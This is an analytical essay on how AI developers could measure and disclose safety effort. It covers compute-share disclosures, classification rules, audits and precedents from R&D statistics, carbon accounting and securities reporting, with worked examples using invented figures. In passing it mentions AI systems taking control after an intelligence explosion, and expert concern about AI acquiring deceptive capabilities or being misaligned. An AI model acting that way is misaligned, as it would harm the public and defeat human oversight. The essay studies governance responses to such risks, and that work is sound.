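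Next, the developer converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. Suppose it runs safety experiments for 1,000 hours on H100s and capabilities experiments for 1,000 hours on newer chips that are two and a half times as fast. The safety experiments take half of the chip-hours, but only 1,000 of the 3,500 H100-equivalent hours, or about 29 percent. How much faster one chip is than another depends on the task, so the conversion ratio is partly a judgement. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use.

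AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, and the company estimates how much of its compute was idle. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, one for a company that is not pacing and one for a company that is:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the data later used for training | 2% | 1% |
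| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities total, which is the sum of the first two rows, falls from 66 to 20 percent. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so in this example the developer could earn more in the short term while its research slowed.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing such a breakdown every two weeks, together with the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with projects that used more compute more likely to be chosen. With 30 independent draws, a project that used a tenth of the non-capabilities compute would have about a 96 percent chance of appearing, and one that used a hundredth would have about a 26 percent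 chance. Sampling non-capabilities projects makes sense because a company under pressure to slow down would want to hide capabilities work among them. It would also let the company keep its most valuable projects secret.

### Where capabilities work ends

Under Dean and Larsen's broad rule, any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work. This includes running experiments to improve algorithms, generating or filtering training data, and training more capable models. The rule is stricter than Anthropic's, under which work that helps safety more than capabilities can still count as safety.

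However, their wording is inconsistent. They define non-capabilities R&D as work with "minimal" effects on capabilities, and safety-related internal use of models as work without "significant" effects. Suppose a method for detecting deception also makes training 1 percent cheaper. Under the first rule, research on it is capabilities work, but a company could argue that it meets the other two. Dean and Larsen think the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains from compute labelled as non-capabilities. That may be true if the aim is only to slow progress, but two companies could still report quite different shares for the same work.

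The compute used for customer conversations is one hard case. Answering a customer's question is not research, but the developer may later train a model on the conversation or a paraphrase of it. Dean and Larsen add the compute for such conversations to the capabilities total. A developer that decides to train on them months later would presumably have to correct disclosures it had already published.

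The developer's own use of its models is harder to classify, because the same coding agent can help a safety researcher and later prepare a training run. Dean and Larsen would divide this compute by purpose, and the log would show which research jobs the agent had launched. But the purpose may differ from the eventual effect. If the agent writes a tool for safety tests and the training team later adopts it, a record made when the tool was written would not include the benefit to capabilities.

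Westover and Sheffield published a separate definition on the same day as Dean and Larsen's proposal, after getting comments from Larsen. They want a category that experts can apply consistently and that companies can't avoid by describing their work differently. They reject counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, even though that would meet both criteria, because companies would then be unable to spend more on safety and because public access to models spreads both the power of AI and knowledge about it.

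As a compromise, they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They also don't worry much about activities that use little compute. This approach is sensible for limiting capabilities, but it would measure safety effort poorly because some important safety research uses little compute.

Dean and Larsen's categories do not include one for all safety work. Safety research that also improves capabilities counts toward the capabilities total, and misuse classifiers have their own line. The non-capabilities line may include work unrelated to safety, since Westover and Sheffield would allow some narrow product development there. The 4 percent in the first example could therefore be higher or lower than the company's actual safety effort.

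### An error of about 6 percent

According to Lifland, a third-party auditor would mainly have to check whether the company used the compute the auditor can see as it claims, and whether it has more compute that the auditor cannot see. Sampling the logs can help only with the first check, because hidden computers would not be in them. For the second, an auditor could compare the logs with purchases of chips and cloud services.

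Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They worry that companies could use outside compute or misclassify work, both of which can happen without deliberate deception. They argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under heavy pressure. This estimate assumes that companies accept those measures, and it is based on reasoning about how companies might evade the rules rather than on a trial inside a company.

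Such an error would matter more for small figures than for large ones. If it means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported a capabilities total of 66 percent might be at 72, about a tenth more than it claimed, while one that reported 15 percent might be at 21, two fifths more. For the 4 percent that goes to non-capabilities R&D in the first example, the possible error would be larger than the figure. An audit precise enough to enforce a limit on capabilities could therefore be too imprecise to check a small safety share.

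Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry a penalty. They would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and later move it into financial reports or give it its own regulation. They expect the threat of liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures themselves, though it would not stop dishonest executives or a group of employees acting without the leadership's knowledge.

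### Doubts about pacing

Dean and Larsen published quickly and are "not very confident" in any particular detail. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast progress as AI systems improve AI. They think this delay alone would most likely not prevent AI systems from taking control, so governments would have to use the extra time to agree on something more lasting.

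A broader objection is that people who support pacing do not agree on what it is. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), which discusses pacing proposals in general, argues that calling for pacing is easy but defending any of the many flawed ways to do it is much harder. Dean and Larsen at least give critics a specific definition and example figures to attack. But Leicht also warns that policymakers may choose a flawed mechanism if nobody has prepared a better one, and a proposal written quickly by people who doubt its details could become that mechanism.

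Gan's model gives a reason to doubt that the capabilities share is the most important number. In the model, a laboratory can take compute for safety research from its customers instead of from capabilities research. If it takes more of its customers' compute early on, the probability of catastrophe ends up within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research, and the capabilities share does not have to fall. This result, like Gan's others, depends on assumptions about risk. Dean and Larsen's full breakdown would show the compute moving from customers to non-capabilities R&D, but a headline about the capabilities total would not.

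### How the two proposals compare

The Partnership on AI and Dean and Larsen want disclosures for different purposes, and their choices mostly follow from that:

| | Partnership on AI | Dean and Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Investors and people concerned about AI's effects | Competitors, regulators and the public |
| Unit | Chosen by the company | Share of compute |
| Boundary | Whatever the company considers material | Any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities |
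| Check | No new requirement | Third-party audit |

The Partnership's draft most resembles the ISSB's standards, from which it takes its structure and some of its terms. In practice it may work more like the SEC's annual cybersecurity disclosures, because a company can answer most of the questions by describing its processes instead of giving figures. A major advantage of the draft is that companies already have the staff and procedures to produce such reports, so they could use it in their next one.

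Dean and Larsen's method resembles the Frascati Manual, since both sort activities by their nature and convert them to a common unit. Unlike answers to R&D surveys, the results would be public. A 15 percent cap on capabilities would give companies a reason to relabel work, as China's tax thresholds did, although they would be trying to stay below the limit rather than reach it. If many developers reported 14.9 percent, an auditor should suspect relabeling.

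Neither proposal would produce a standard figure for staff time. The metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 could help, because they include how researchers divide their time. As AI agents take over more of the work, a laboratory might use more compute for safety while its researchers spend fewer hours on it. Publishing both the compute share and staff hours would show this, whereas the compute share alone would suggest that effort had simply increased. Anthropic's September measurements partly overlap with these metrics, but the share of work led by AI does not show how the company's staff divide their time between safety and capabilities.

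## One laboratory's safety effort counted under different rules

Suppose an AI laboratory employs staff equal to 1,000 full-time equivalents (FTEs). The laboratory and all its numbers are invented. Its staff divide their time as follows:

- 700 FTE train more capable models
- 40 do interpretability research, which studies how models work inside
- 120 do preference training, which teaches models to give the kinds of answers people prefer
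- 40 run routine tests before each release
- 60 run filters that block misuse
- 40 work on security, mainly to stop outsiders stealing the models

Preference training is dual-purpose, because it can make a model both more likely to refuse to help a criminal and more pleasant to use.

### From 30 percent to 4.7 percent

The laboratory could count all work outside capability training as safety, which would include 300 of its 1,000 people, or 30 percent. This broad count is defensible because the models would probably be more dangerous without these people. But it treats preference training entirely as safety work, and it includes security staff who protect trade secrets as well as the public.

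A manager who thinks preference training serves both purposes equally might count half of it. That removes 60 FTE and leaves 240 of 1,000, or 24 percent. The half is only a convention, and timesheets would not help much in choosing a fraction, since the same hour of work can make the model both safer and more popular. Counting a quarter would give 21 percent, and counting three quarters would give 27 percent.

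The laboratory could also count only research as the Frascati Manual defines it, meaning work that is novel, creative, uncertain, systematic and reproducible. It would then treat testing, filters and security as routine operations and remove their 140 FTE from both the safety figure and the total. Preference training would stay in the total as capability research, because the laboratory judges that its main purpose is to improve capability. Safety research would be 40 of 860 FTE, or 4.7 percent.

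| Activity | FTE | Safety FTE, broad count | Safety FTE, half of preference training | Safety FTE, research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability training | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Preference training | 120 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Routine testing | 40 | 40 | 40 | Outside the count |
| Misuse filters | 60 | 60 | 60 | Outside the count |
| Security | 40 | 40 | 40 | Outside the count |
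| Safety total | | 300 | 240 | 40 |
| Measured against | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 |
| **Safety share** | | **30%** | **24%** | **4.7%** |

The staff do the same work in every column. Counting all preference training as capability work lowers the broad figure by 12 percentage points, and no longer counting the routine work as safety lowers it by another 14. The total is also smaller, which raises the figure by less than one point.

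A second invented laboratory might have 700 FTE on capability training and 300 on interpretability, and it would report 30 percent under all three rules. A reader who saw only the broad count would think the two laboratories were equally committed to safety research, although the second has more than seven times as many people doing it.

### Judgements that could change the 4.7 percent

The classification of preference training affects the safety share most. The Frascati definition separates research from other work but does not separate safety from capability, so the laboratory needs another rule to do that. If it decided that the preference training team's main purpose was safety, the safety share would quadruple to 160 of 860, or 18.6 percent.

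Dean and Larsen's broad rule would leave less room for argument, since preference training would clearly count as capabilities work. But so would any interpretability research that helped engineers train better models. If a quarter of the interpretability research did, the laboratory would report 30 of 860, or 3.5 percent.

Westover and Sheffield suggest that if their definition proves hard to apply, one way to simplify it would be to stop exempting "narrow safety activities" from the capabilities total. The total could then include all 40 interpretability researchers, which would leave the laboratory with no safety research to report.

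Anthropic's rule counts ties as capability work. If the invented laboratory considers preference training a tie, all 120 FTE count as capability, but all of them could move to safety if it thinks the safety benefit is slightly greater. Splitting the work in proportion to its benefits would avoid this jump, but someone would have to estimate the proportions.

Whether testing counts as research is also open to dispute, because the Frascati Manual includes devising better tests. If half the laboratory's testers spent their time devising new tests, its safety share would be 60 of 880, or 6.8 percent.

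The laboratory might go further and claim that all its testing is research. The OECD's guidelines count secondary activities such as testing and quality control as R&D if an organization does them primarily in the interests of R&D. The laboratory could argue that it runs the tests mainly so its researchers know what to fix. The count would then be 80 of 900, or 8.9 percent. The claim would be weak if the laboratory ran the same tests before every release and rarely changed a model because of them.

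Anthropic seems to have counted testing more broadly. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists evaluation tests, alignment and interpretability as examples of the safety work in the company's 6 percent. Some of that compute may therefore have gone to tests that a strict research count would exclude.

Most work on the filters is routine, but some could be what the OECD calls feedback R&D. For example, if users found a way around the filters that no known method could stop, the work of staff looking for a solution could count as R&D. Ten FTE of such work would raise the share to 50 of 870, or 5.7 percent.

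Whether security counts depends partly on whether the measure is staff or spending. By convention, the OECD leaves indirect support, including security, out of the count of R&D staff but includes an allowance for it in R&D spending, as part of overheads. If everyone at the laboratory costs the same, safety's share of research spending would remain 4.7 percent with the security bill spread evenly across staff, but would rise to 8.9 percent with the whole bill charged to safety research.

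The strict test should also apply to the 700 capability staff. Perhaps 160 of them keep computers running and process data by established methods, and much of this work is routine if running a filter is. Removing those 160 FTE would leave 40 safety FTE in a total of 700, or 5.7 percent. A laboratory that applied the strict test only to its capability staff, and counted all 300 others as safety, could report 300 of 840, or 35.7 percent.

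A cautious estimate in one year can also make later progress look larger than it was. The GHG Protocol drafts would advise companies not to let cautious estimates overstate base-year emissions, because later cuts would then look too large. For a safety share, the risk is understating the first year. If the laboratory counted no preference training as safety in its first year and 30 FTE in its second, after keeping better records, its share would rise from 4.7 to 8.1 percent without any change in the work.

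### Adding a half-owned venture

Now suppose the laboratory also owns half of a venture with 20 interpretability researchers and no other research staff. The research count has three possible results, depending on how the laboratory draws its organizational boundary:

- If it controls the venture and reports by control, it includes all 20, which makes 60 of 880, or 6.8 percent.
- If it reports by equity share, it includes 10, which makes 50 of 870, or 5.7 percent.
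- If it reports by control but does not control the venture, it includes none and stays at 40 of 860, or 4.7 percent.

The figure would also be 6.8 percent for a laboratory that had no venture and had half its testers devising new tests. A reader given only the percentage could not tell the two cases apart.

A company could also use the boundary to remove capability work from its count. If the laboratory moved 200 capability staff into another venture that it did not control, its safety share would rise to 40 of 660, or 6.1 percent. Carbon accountants face a similar problem with leased equipment. At a meeting in July 2026, a member of the GHG Protocol working group warned that companies might lower their reported scope 1 and 2 emissions by leasing assets instead of owning them, although actual emissions would not change.

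The group had not settled how to treat leased assets. In an indicative poll of 42 members, 13 wanted to follow the balance sheet, 9 wanted to follow the right to use the asset, 12 wanted the method to depend on how the company had drawn its boundary, and 8 abstained. An AI standard would need a similar rule for contractors and rented computers.

### Separate lines for work outside the company

A disclosure modelled on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's scopes would list outside work on separate lines. Suppose the laboratory pays a university for interpretability research that takes 25 FTE, and pays contractors for 300 FTE of research on training data for its next model. It also estimates that its customers use 90 FTE to check the model's answers in their own products.

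| Line | Safety FTE | Capability FTE |
|---|---|---|
| In-house research | 40 | 820 |
| Purchased research | 25 | 300 |
| Downstream work by customers | 90 | Not estimated |

If the laboratory did not control the 20-person venture, it could report its half, 10 FTE, on a further line for investments.

These lines make it harder to combine the numbers selectively. If the laboratory added the university's researchers but left out the contractors, it could claim 65 of 885, or 7.3 percent. Including both groups gives 65 of 1,185, or 5.5 percent.

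Downstream work is harder to interpret than downstream emissions. Lower emissions are generally better, but customers might spend more time checking a model because they are careful or because the laboratory sold them an unreliable one. The laboratory would also have to ask customers for the data or guess, so this figure would probably be the least accurate.

### A fixed metric, or no number at all

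A SASB-style metric would settle these choices before the laboratory began to count. For example, it could require the laboratory to report the average FTE over the financial year whose main task was interpretability research or developing new safety tests, as a percentage of all R&D staff. It could cover every business in the company's consolidated accounts, exclude contractors and treat preference training as capability work. If the laboratory consolidated the venture and all its testing was routine, it would have to report 6.8 percent. It would also report its 880 R&D staff as an activity metric, so readers could see the laboratory's size.

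The main advantage of this metric is that another developer using it would count the same things. But whoever writes the definition would strongly influence the result. If they classified preference training as safety, the laboratory would report 180 of 880, or 20.5 percent. A laboratory that moved people into a promising new field might also see its share fall until someone revised the standard.

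The SEC's annual cybersecurity disclosures would not yield a percentage, because Item 106 covers processes and oversight rather than resources. The laboratory could write that it tests every model before release and that its chief scientist reports to the board twice a year. If the filters failed, the laboratory could file an incident report modeled on Item 1.05 without saying how many people ran them.

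### What a reader would need to convert the figures

A reader could recalculate most of these shares if the laboratory published the FTE for each of its six activities. With only the 4.7 percent and the total of 860, the reader could calculate the number of safety researchers (40) but not the 30 percent share, which also depends on the numbers for preference training, testing, filters and security. A staff breakdown based on Dean and Larsen's categories would need extra lines for preference training and safety research.

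For the other conversions, the laboratory would also have to disclose:

- the rule it used for dual-purpose work, and any fraction it counted as safety
- how much of the work on testing, filters, security and capability training was research rather than routine operations
- for each venture, the laboratory's ownership share, whether it has control, and the number of safety and capability staff
- purchased safety and capability work, on separate lines

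With the ownership details, a reader could switch from control to equity share, for instance, by subtracting 10 FTE from both the 60 and the 880. The details would not show whether the laboratory had classified its projects honestly, but they would at least help readers distinguish disagreements about the rules from disagreements about the facts.

Converting a staff share into a compute share would require knowing how much compute each activity uses. If each FTE in capability or preference training used ten times as much compute as one in interpretability, interpretability would make up 4.7 percent of the laboratory's research staff but only about 0.5 percent of its research compute.

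## What the precedents share and where AI safety work differs

The table below compares the five precedents. It shows the years from the first standard or official guidance to an early mandate, meaning a law or binding rule that required companies to report.

| Regime | What companies report | Boundary rule | Who wanted the data | Years to a mandate | Who checks | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
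| Frascati Manual | Money and staff for R&D | Five criteria for each activity | Governments comparing countries | Varies by country | Statistical offices, for plausibility | British survey missed many small companies |
| Research tax relief | Spending on qualifying R&D | Legal definition of R&D | Tax authorities deciding whom to pay | None: the rules were law from the start | Tax authorities, partly through random audits | Relabelling and careless claims |
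| Greenhouse Gas Protocol | Emissions in tonnes | Ownership or control, then three scopes | Companies expecting regulation, then investors and customers | 12, to Britain's 2013 rule on emissions | Nobody under the Protocol itself, though laws can add a check | Optional methods that make figures hard to compare |
| SASB and ISSB | Industry metrics, governance, strategy and risks | Financial materiality | Investors | Under 3, from the ISSB's 2023 standards to Chile's 2026 mandate | Assurance practitioners, where a law or the company calls for them | Companies can leave metrics out |
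| SEC cybersecurity rules | Material incidents and management processes | Financial materiality | Investors | 12, from the 2011 guidance to the 2023 rule | SEC staff, and courts after the event | Vague filings |

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the sustainability standards and the SEC's rules all grew out of methods or guidance that companies could use before a binding rule existed. *Unmitigated?*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2026), describes how this happened with climate reporting. Companies first reported in whatever form they liked. Researchers then measured what companies published, an international task force issued a common framework in 2017, and governments eventually made reporting compulsory. The paper places AI at the start of the same sequence.

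This progression can also reverse. The SEC adopted a climate rule that never took effect, and the EU has exempted many companies it once meant to cover. Research tax relief never followed this progression.

Two of the regimes took 12 years to reach a mandate, and California's law, which names the Protocol, came 22 years after the Protocol's first edition. The ISSB looks much faster because it took over the task force's structure and SASB's metrics. Counted from the 2017 framework, Chile's mandate took more than eight years. Frontier AI could change a great deal in that time, so anyone writing an AI standard has good reason to start from existing definitions.

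Tax relief has the strictest checks, probably because the tax authority loses money on every false claim it accepts. A statistical office that accepts a false figure loses only some accuracy, so phone calls and comparisons are enough. Investors who bought shares because of a misleading filing can sue. If an AI developer overstates its safety share, the people harmed may be members of the public who never read the figure and could not prove that it harmed them. An AI disclosure regime would therefore have to appoint someone to check the figure on their behalf.

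Most of the failures came from choices that the rules left to companies, such as which costs to call research or which metrics to skip. The exception is the British research survey, where the statisticians' list of companies was faulty. That failure is the least likely to recur with frontier AI, since regulators already know who the main developers are.

### The case for borrowing

In *AI-Related Risk*, a paper for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, Witzel and Bhargava (2023) argue for including AI in ESG reporting. In their view, AI governance had produced many lists of principles but little guidance on applying them. Sustainability reporting had the same problem but was further ahead in turning principles into named responsibilities and metrics. It was also about to get a single global baseline from the ISSB, and they thought it would be imprudent to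 leave AI out.

Witzel and Bhargava would keep the ISSB's four-part structure and add a statement of context, in which a company explains whether it develops AI, buys it or hosts it for others. Companies that use only low-risk AI would report little. They also found SASB's software standard inadequate, because it covers privacy and security in general but not whether a model is accurate, fair or explainable. They suggested that AI developers might need their own industry standard.

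A separate standard would suit frontier developers, who have little in common with a payroll software company. However, the paper's sample questions cover topics such as the programmers' experience, the choice of training data and the energy used in training, and none concerns the staff, money or compute devoted to safety. The paper therefore supports borrowing a structure but does not address the problem of the boundary rule.

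Allison-Hope and colleagues add that borrowed frameworks give developers and their customers a common language. A bank or hospital that buys an AI model may never have dealt with AI safety specialists, but it has probably used the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. Under these principles, the severity of a harm depends on how many people it affects, how grave it is and whether anyone can put it right. Using the same criteria for AI would also spare companies a growing number of "similar-but-slightly-different" rules.

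Saeri and colleagues would borrow the idea that different companies should report different things. Every large company would report on a short list of common AI risks, on the risks its industry is especially vulnerable to, and on the risks it is responsible for because of its role in AI. For example, a bank that deploys AI agents would report on AI-assisted cyberattacks because it is large, on fraud because it is in finance, and on the risks of agents interacting because it deploys them.

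According to Witzel and Bhargava, the philosopher James Brusseau found existing ESG ratings inadequate for AI and proposed a model based on principles of AI ethics instead. However, *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns developers against reinventing methods that other industries already have. It accepts that AI risk combines traits in an unusual way, but argues that each trait is familiar from another field. AI risk changes fast, as financial markets do, and often involves an adversary, as in cybersecurity. It also covers many kinds of harm, like the risks large enterprises manage, and falls largely on outsiders, like the harms covered by environmental assessment.

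This is a good argument for borrowing techniques, but weaker evidence that they will work together. A bank that misjudges a fast-moving market usually loses its own money and soon finds out. Environmental assessors deal with harm to others, but they often have years to do it. None of the four fields shows what happens when a company has to report a danger that changes within months and mostly threatens other people. Each difference therefore needs to be tested separately against the precedent it is supposed to undermine.

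### Effort has no natural unit of result

Emissions cuts at different factories can be added together because a tonne cut at one has the same effect on the atmosphere as a tonne cut at another. AI safety research has no comparable unit. Two developers could each assign 20 people to it, and one team might find a reliable way to detect deception while the other finds nothing.

The Frascati Manual has never had a unit for measuring results either, and governments still find its figures useful. Even the tonne used in emissions reporting depends partly on a convention, because companies have to convert methane and other gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

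Because AI safety work has no unit equivalent to a tonne of emissions, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol can't serve as a model for setting science-based targets. The Science Based Targets initiative can compare a company's emissions target with a temperature goal because scientists can estimate how much warming emissions cause. Nobody can similarly calculate how much safety compute would keep the risk of a catastrophe below one percent. A target of a third of the budget may be a sensible political demand, but it can't be "science-based" in that sense. An AI standard can still use the Protocol's rules on ownership and control, which don't depend on measuring tonnes.

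A related objection is that more safety effort need not mean less risk. Research spending does not guarantee discoveries either, but few people would take a drug company's large research budget as proof that its pills are safe, whereas readers might well take a high safety share as proof that a developer is safe. The share could even rise because the danger has risen. A developer whose new model turns out to be good at hacking may have to double its safety team and could still be less safe than it was a year earlier.

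One company's figures can also leave out what happens elsewhere. Allison-Hope and colleagues compare this to selling a fossil fuel asset, which moves the climate risk to the buyer without reducing it. Similarly, if one developer withholds a dangerous model and a competitor releases an equivalent one, the public may be no safer.

A standard could reduce the misunderstanding by linking effort to particular dangers. In an exploratory analysis, Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the world's 100 largest companies reported measures against AI risks but rarely stated which measure addressed which risk. Risk management standards also require an organization to assess whether its measures work, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares them with AI developers' own safety frameworks. A developer could therefore report how many people worked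 on preventing cyberattacks, what their tests found and what risk remained with the safeguards in place.

That disclosure would be better than a single percentage, but much longer. The objection rules out using any input figure as a safety rating. The Frascati Manual can still serve as a model for measuring effort, because it was never meant to show whether the research succeeded.

### Totals from a handful of companies

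A published total hides individual answers only if enough companies contribute to it. If three developers confidentially report 150, 250 and 400 safety FTE and the office publishes the sum of 800, the largest developer can subtract its own 400 and learn that its two rivals have 400 between them. If the smallest has already announced its 150, the largest can also work out that the third has 250.

The statistical office could hide the developers' individual figures by adding them to a total for several hundred software companies. But the published total would then show almost nothing about frontier AI, which the data were collected to measure.

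Developers could instead report confidentially to a regulator that publishes no totals. Saeri and colleagues found that few such channels existed for AI in August 2026. In the EU, companies that build the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for widespread harm must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, which keeps the reports confidential. Both channels concern incidents, but a government could add a question about staff or compute.

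Confidential reports would help officials notice a collapse in safety work but would not let investors, researchers or the public compare developers. Saeri and colleagues therefore want confidential reports to complement public ones rather than replace them.

Frontier AI has too few developers for a confidential survey to produce public figures about it. The manual's definitions remain usable, but public figures would need checks closer to those for tax relief, because companies would have more reason to inflate them.

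### Harm that investors do not bear

Financial materiality lets companies leave out dangers that fall mainly on others. Saeri and colleagues looked for signs of this in the public documents of 200 companies, made up of the 100 largest in the world by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They checked 539 documents against a list of 24 AI risks, then compared the results with the judgements of 272 experts on how severe each risk was, which industries it threatened and who should deal with it.

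About a third of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, the estimated share was 62 percent, with a likely range of 54 to 70 percent. The experts expected some of the most severe harms by 2030 to come from concentration of power, from companies and states racing at the expense of safety, and from AI acquiring dangerous capabilities such as deception. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged either of the first two risks, and only 4 percent acknowledged dangerous capabilities. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination in 85 percent of cases but misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, in only 15 percent.

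Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if their industry was vulnerable to it. The probability rose by about 7 percentage points for each step on the experts' five-point vulnerability scale. But companies that the experts held responsible for addressing a risk were no more likely to mention it than other companies. This is roughly what one would expect if companies mainly report risks that could hurt them.

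The study does not directly test financial materiality, since it also covered documents that companies wrote for readers other than investors. Some companies may have left out concentration of power because they considered it speculative. The sample also excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded when the researchers drew it. Even so, the pattern suggests that companies will not voluntarily disclose the most serious dangers.

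One defence of financial materiality is that serious harms eventually reach the company's accounts. Witzel and Bhargava give the example of Google, whose shares fell 9 percent in a day in February 2023, a loss of about $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error. The fall shows that AI can be financially material, but the error hurt hardly anyone outside the company, so the size of a share-price fall can be a poor measure of harm.

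A better defence concerns investors who own shares in companies across the whole economy. If a pension fund owns 1 percent of every company and a developer saves $100 million by testing less, the fund's share of the gain is $1 million. If the model then causes $1 billion of damage to other companies, the fund loses $10 million. Such an investor would want to know about the reduced testing even if the developer never paid for the damage. Witzel and Bhargava acknowledge this argument, although their proposal covers only risks to the individual company. The argument still doesn't cover harm to people that never reduces the value of any company.

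Impact materiality, which the EU already uses alongside the financial test, is a more complete answer to the objection. Because of the objection, the SEC's rules and the ISSB's standards cannot be the only basis for AI safety disclosure, but their formats could still be used with a wider test.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, would still keep the financial test. They propose SEC guidance on AI, a new item on Form 8-K for material AI incidents and a permanent section on AI in annual reports. A company would have to report any AI failure that seriously affected its operations, customers, legal compliance or finances, such as a model mispricing its loans. Courts and investors already understand that kind of test, which is an advantage over thresholds based on a model's abilities.

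Companies also rarely use the existing form to report bad news about AI. Among 7,440 filings on AI with enough text to classify, about two thirds were positive and 18 percent negative, and few discussed safety. An AI model classified the filings, so the percentages may be somewhat off. A dedicated item on the form would probably lead companies to report more bad news, but mostly the kind that hurts the company itself.

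Private companies are a further gap, because the SEC's regular reporting rules don't apply to them. Strauss and colleagues blame a 2012 law that raised the main threshold for compulsory registration from 500 shareholders to 2,000, and they want the SEC to count the individual investors behind pooled investment vehicles. Anthropic has since gone public, but a developer could still avoid rules that depend on a stock market listing by staying private.

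### Rules that change more slowly than the work

Ziosi and colleagues note that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards every five years, while the International Electrotechnical Commission may take three to twelve. An AI laboratory can reorganize its research several times in that period. Allison-Hope and colleagues give the EU's AI Act as an example of legislation lagging behind the technology, because its drafting began before generative AI became prominent.

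Developers' own safety frameworks change much faster than formal standards, but Ziosi and colleagues found that they often leave out basic matters, such as how the company defines risk or why it chose a particular threshold. Formal standards deal with such questions more carefully, partly because people from many organizations have to agree on the text. The researchers therefore recommend combining the rigour of the standards with the specific features of the companies' frameworks.

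A standard could separate the parts that should last from those that will soon be out of date. Allison-Hope and colleagues suggest putting general aims and processes in law and leaving most technical detail to industry standards, which are easier to update. In a standard for measuring safety effort, the definition of a full-time equivalent could stay fixed for a decade, while a list of examples is updated to show how to classify the latest training methods. The OECD did something similar when it issued guidance on software without rewriting the Frascati Manual.

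Entire disclosure frameworks can also change quickly. The voluntary reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process launched in February 2025. Twenty-four organizations submitted reports in the first round, and reviewers found the answers vague and hard to compare. According to Saeri and colleagues, a second version followed 15 months later, in May 2026, with structured questions and separate ones for model developers and companies that deploy AI.

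Fast revision does not guarantee the right questions. The new version still has no questions about which AI risks companies face or which measure addresses which risk. Frequent changes also make trends harder to follow, unless companies publish the first year's figure under both the old and new rules.

Slow revision therefore doesn't rule out following the precedents, but it is a reason to design the standard differently. It would make a standard unworkable only if the core definition included this year's research methods.

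### When AI does more of the research

Full-time equivalents measure effort well only if people do most of the work. If a team of ten safety researchers learns to use AI agents and completes five times as many experiments, the staff count is still ten. If the laboratory then moves five of them to other projects, reported effort falls by half, although the remaining five still complete two and a half times as many experiments as the original team did without agents.

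The Frascati Manual partly addresses this, because it measures spending as well as staff. Spending would include the cost of running the agents, and compute used for safety could be listed separately. Both figures would still reflect the work after most of the people had left it.

Staff time would still be worth reporting alongside compute, since it shows how much human attention the work receives. At Anthropic, for example, only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that an automated system flags reach a person.

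The manual also requires every R&D project to involve a researcher, which an AI standard would need to adapt. It could count a project as research if a named person set the question and was accountable for the result, even if AI agents did all the work in between. Automation therefore makes FTE inadequate as the sole basis for a standard, but the manual's method of classifying work by purpose still largely applies.

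### What attackers could learn

Companies worry that describing their safeguards will help people get around them. Saeri and colleagues reply that a company can name a risk without describing its defences. For example, a bank that acknowledges the danger of AI-assisted fraud tells criminals nothing new.

A safety share is even less sensitive, because a percentage doesn't help anyone break into a model. A detailed breakdown could be more useful to an attacker. If a developer reported that the number of people working to prevent biological misuse had fallen from twelve to two, someone planning such misuse might choose that developer's models. But the public would also be very interested in that fact.

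To address this conflict, Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025) propose in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers document their safety practices for an independent auditor, who would protect their trade secrets. The public would see only broad categories and the auditor's conclusion. Few auditors are currently equipped to do this. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists a young reporting culture, limited infrastructure and weak legal protection for researchers among the obstacles to independent evaluation.

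Secrecy therefore affects how much detail companies publish and who sees the rest, but it doesn't rule out any of the precedents. The SEC has already shown that a rule can drop operational detail and still require companies to report.

### Could disclosure become box-ticking?

Another criticism is that even under a carefully designed standard, companies might learn to fill in the forms without changing what they do, and the completed forms might still reassure readers.

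Kierans and colleagues base their warning on Japan's nuclear industry, where formal procedures for managing risk hid problems they should have exposed before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. They cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that the industry tended to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" and that this contributed to the disaster.

Kierans and colleagues still want companies to keep records, but ones that show how a company dealt with a safety problem, including the trade-offs it made and its reasons. Their positive example is aviation software, where developers must, throughout a program's life, keep records that the authorities can trace and audit. A developer might meet that standard with a record of a failed test, the resulting change and the repeat test, but not with a claim that it takes testing seriously.

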